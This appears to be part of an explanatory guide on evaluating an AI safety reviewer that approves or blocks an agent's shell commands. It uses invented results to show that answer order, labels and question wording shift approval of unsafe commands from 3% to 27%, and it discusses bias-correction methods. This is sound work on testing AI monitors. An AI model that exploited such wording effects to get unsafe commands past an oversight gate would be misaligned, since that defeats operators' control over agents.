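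Each version for the reviewer also allows the answer "It depends on something the record doesn't show", which may weaken any lean towards "no", as a similar option did in Song and colleagues' study. The evaluator counts these answers and refusals separately. The evaluator can also include a few commands with an obvious answer, such as one that only lists a folder's contents. A model that gets these wrong only when A means "no" has trouble with the format. Bean and colleagues recommend checking separately for formatting problems in this way, and testing the program that reads the answers.

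### A model that passes in one version

These are invented results for the 100 unsafe commands:

| Question | Answers, in order | Approves | Blocks | Depends | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the agent run it? | Yes, no | 3 | 85 | 10 | 2 |
| Should the agent run it? | No, yes | 5 | 82 | 11 | 2 |
| Should we block it? | Yes, no | 27 | 58 | 12 | 3 |
| Should we block it? | No, yes | 19 | 67 | 11 | 3 |
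| Should the agent run it? | A = yes, B = no | 8 | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Should the agent run it? | A = no, B = yes | 14 | 73 | 11 | 2 |
| Should we block it? | A = yes, B = no | 17 | 70 | 10 | 3 |
| Should we block it? | A = no, B = yes | 11 | 77 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | | 13 | 74 | 10.5 | 2.5 |

An evaluator who used only the question in the top row would report 3% approvals and pass the model, even after repeating the question a thousand times. Under the full design, the model fails on both the average (13%) and the highest figure (27%).

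With "yes" and "no" as the answers, the reviewer approves 4% of commands on average when "no" means blocking and 23% when "no" means approving. When letters replace the words, the figures are 11% and 14%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from a bias toward answering "no", the same kind of bias that Huang measured by reversing moral questions.

The evaluator should also count how often the reviewer approves each command, because the average doesn't show whether the reviewer always approves the same ones. Suppose it approves two commands in all eight versions, 29 in some versions and 69 in none. Approving the first two is a clear failure of judgment. Its approval of the 29 depends on how the evaluator asks.

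The evaluator can check these results against the reviewer's percentages. Suppose the reviewer puts the risk below 10% for 14 of the commands, and its answers imply a risk below 10% for 12 when it is asked for the chance that nothing important is lost. Under the stated rule, it should approve those commands, so the percentages support the average of 13% better than the 3% in the top row. The evaluator should also check whether the reviewer approves these same commands, since similar totals could come from different ones.

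The result can also change with how the evaluator handles the other answers. If the company's software stops a command only when the reviewer clearly blocks it, "depends" answers and refusals also let the command run, and the top row's failure rate becomes 15%. If those answers go to a human, the rate stays at 3%. Dropping them would give 3 out of 88, or 3.4%, which isn't the failure rate of either system.

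Even the top row alone is weak evidence that the reviewer meets the 5% mark, because 3 approvals in 100 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. To find the uncertainty of the average over all versions, the evaluator should first average the eight answers to each command and then calculate the uncertainty across the 100 commands, because the eight answers are not independent.

*AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests whether models abandon correct answers when a user suggests a wrong one, averages in this way over three sets of prompts chosen in advance. It warns that the resulting interval doesn't cover wordings outside the test. A ninth version of the reviewer's question could likewise produce an approval rate above 27%.

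### Subtracting the bias

If the evaluator can see the token probabilities, another option is to estimate the model's bias toward particular answers and correct for it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method of this kind, called contextual calibration. It replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A", measures how likely the model is to give each answer, and divides the model's probabilities for real questions by these figures. When a model with 175 billion parameters sorted news stories by topic with no examples in the prompt, this raised its accuracy from 44% to 74%.

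But "N/A" isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of asking whether one sentence follows from another. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model tends to say that one follows from the other. Subtracting that tendency would bias the real answers.

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) compared two corrections on 16 open models, using factual questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?". One correction was based on how far the model leaned toward "yes" or "no" when given no question. In one setting, this correction reversed the direction of the average bias but left its size about the same. In another, 44% of the bias remained.

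The other correction estimated the model's average bias from similar questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. It subtracts the average difference between log *p*(Yes) and log *p*(No) on those questions from the difference on each question being corrected. If log *p*(Yes) − log *p*(No) averages −1.2 but is −0.5 on a particular question, the corrected difference is −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, and the answer becomes "yes". This came within 10% of removing the average bias in all four combinations of dataset and prompt, and average accuracy rose slightly.

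This correction would ruin the reviewer's test if the evaluator estimated the lean from "Should the agent run it?" alone. All 100 commands are unsafe, so the right answer to that question is always "no", and subtracting the average lead could make a perfect reviewer approve about half of the commands. The evaluator has to estimate the lean from both that question and "Should we block it?", because a consistent reviewer's "yes" and "no" answers balance only across such pairs.

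A correction made for one test also can't be safely reused on another. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tried this with 12 open models. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Transfers succeeded only 10% of the time between prompt formats, 10% between related models and 22% between datasets. About 100 questions with known answers were usually enough to make a new correction. But commercial services rarely provide the token probabilities needed to make one, so for many models the evaluator can only balance the questions.

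### Findings that survive a change of format

When researchers want to know how judgments are related, rather than whether a model meets a pass mark, they can repeat the study in another format and see whether the relationship holds. Saim and Jiang (2026) did this in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*. GPT-5.4 played 50 fictional characters in 500 social situations and chose whether each character would fake an emotion, work on changing the feeling, or express it openly. In a second run, it rated each of the three responses from 1 to 5.

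More conscientious characters chose to change the feeling more often (a correlation of 0.60) and rated that response higher (0.63). Every correlation that was statistically significant for the choices had the same direction for the ratings. The direction reversed for one correlation that narrowly missed significance, with more agreeable characters choosing to fake an emotion less often (−0.28) but rating faking slightly higher (+0.12). The check therefore supports the strong relationships, though it covered only one model and one way of describing the characters. It also can't show whether the characters would choose each response equally often in both formats, and a pass mark depends on how often they choose it.

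*GYROval* (September 2026) shows how scores and rankings can behave differently. It gives 20 models 224 situations covering every combination of seven topics, eight values and four roles. Each situation has two acceptable options, and the evaluation measures how often models choose the more secular or more individually free one. On average, they chose it 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. With a pass mark of 70%, the same models' average would fail in the first role and pass in the second.

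The models' ranking was more stable across roles than chance would produce, but mainly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, while gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on one of the two value scales. On that scale, the average rank correlation between roles was 0.35. Changing the role also changes what the model has to decide, so some of these differences may be reasonable.

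### When averaging mixes different questions

Averaging results across answer formats can produce a number with no useful meaning, such as the average of a risk estimate and an approval rate. The reviewer's percentage risk estimates are better reported alongside the approval rate, as a check on it.

This objection also applies when the formats are meant to measure the same thing but don't. In *GYROval*, Chetvergov and colleagues required evidence that their ratings, choices and written answers agreed before combining them. The results didn't meet that standard, so the researchers reported a separate profile for each format. Models' answers to a values questionnaire and their written answers to situations had a median rank correlation of 0.04, so an average of the two would probably not have described either accurately.

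The objection has little force against changes in order or labels, because no sensible reviewer would approve a command only when "yes" comes second. It may have more force against reversing the question. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) warns that a changed prompt can alter what a model assumes about facts the researcher left out. For example, "Should we block it?" might suggest that someone has already found a problem. That would make a reviewer more cautious, so it can't explain why the invented reviewer approves more commands when asked this way. The evaluator can reduce the risk of such assumptions by stating in every version that all commands go to the reviewer automatically.

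### What the extra versions cost

An evaluator can test eight versions without making more calls by repeating each version less often. For 100 commands, asking one version eight times takes 800 calls, and so does asking each of eight versions once. The second plan is usually better, for the same reason that adding new instruments was better than adding repeats in Hung's calculations.

*GYROval* asked most models every question 30 times at a setting that made their answers nearly identical. By its own calculation, the 6,338 to 11,200 answers from each model gave only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones. It always showed the two options in the same order, and the option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 situations where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore appear to hold secular or freedom-loving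 views. A pilot found no large effect of order, but its details have not survived. Reversing the order in 15 of the 30 repeats would have tested for such an effect without any extra calls.

Direct comparisons at equal cost show smaller gains. *GYROval* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which changing the order of the options, instead of taking more repeats, raised the rate of agreement from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT.

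Running all eight versions is harder to justify when each trial is a long agent run or needs an expert to grade it. The evaluator can instead give each command one version, chosen at random. This still estimates the average approval rate fairly, but it can't show which commands the reviewer would judge differently in another version. If eight versions are too many to prepare, Brucks and Toubia recommend balancing at least the order and the labels.

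### Testing a yes-or-no gate

If the company will always ask "Should the agent run it?" and let software act on the answer, the approval rate for that exact question matters most. The 27% came from a question that nobody will use, so it is a poor reason to reject the system. Wallach and colleagues likewise argue that a measurement is valid only for a particular context and purpose.

The objection holds only as long as the company keeps the same prompt, model and software. In the invented example, the approval rate rises from 3% to 27% if an engineer later changes the question to "Should we block it?" If results vary widely across versions, the company should repeat the test after even a small edit. The gate's result also doesn't show that the model recognises unsafe commands in general.

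A test of the gate needs safe commands too, because a reviewer that always answers "no" would score perfectly on the unsafe ones. Suppose that, with "yes" listed first, the reviewer approves 62% of safe commands when asked whether to run them and 91% when asked whether to block them. Suppose also that a safe command carries a 1% risk and that anything other than approval stops a command.

With the stated costs, running a safe command gains 0.9 times the value of the disk space on average, and running an unsafe one loses twice that value. Asking whether to run the command prevents 24 more of every 100 unsafe commands than the question that failed the test, but it also blocks 29 more of every 100 safe ones. It is the better question only if more than about 35% of the agents' commands are unsafe. Below that share, the question that failed the test would serve the company better, unless some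 losses are too severe to accept for any amount of disk space. The company therefore has to test the gate on a realistic mix of commands and limit how many safe ones it may block.
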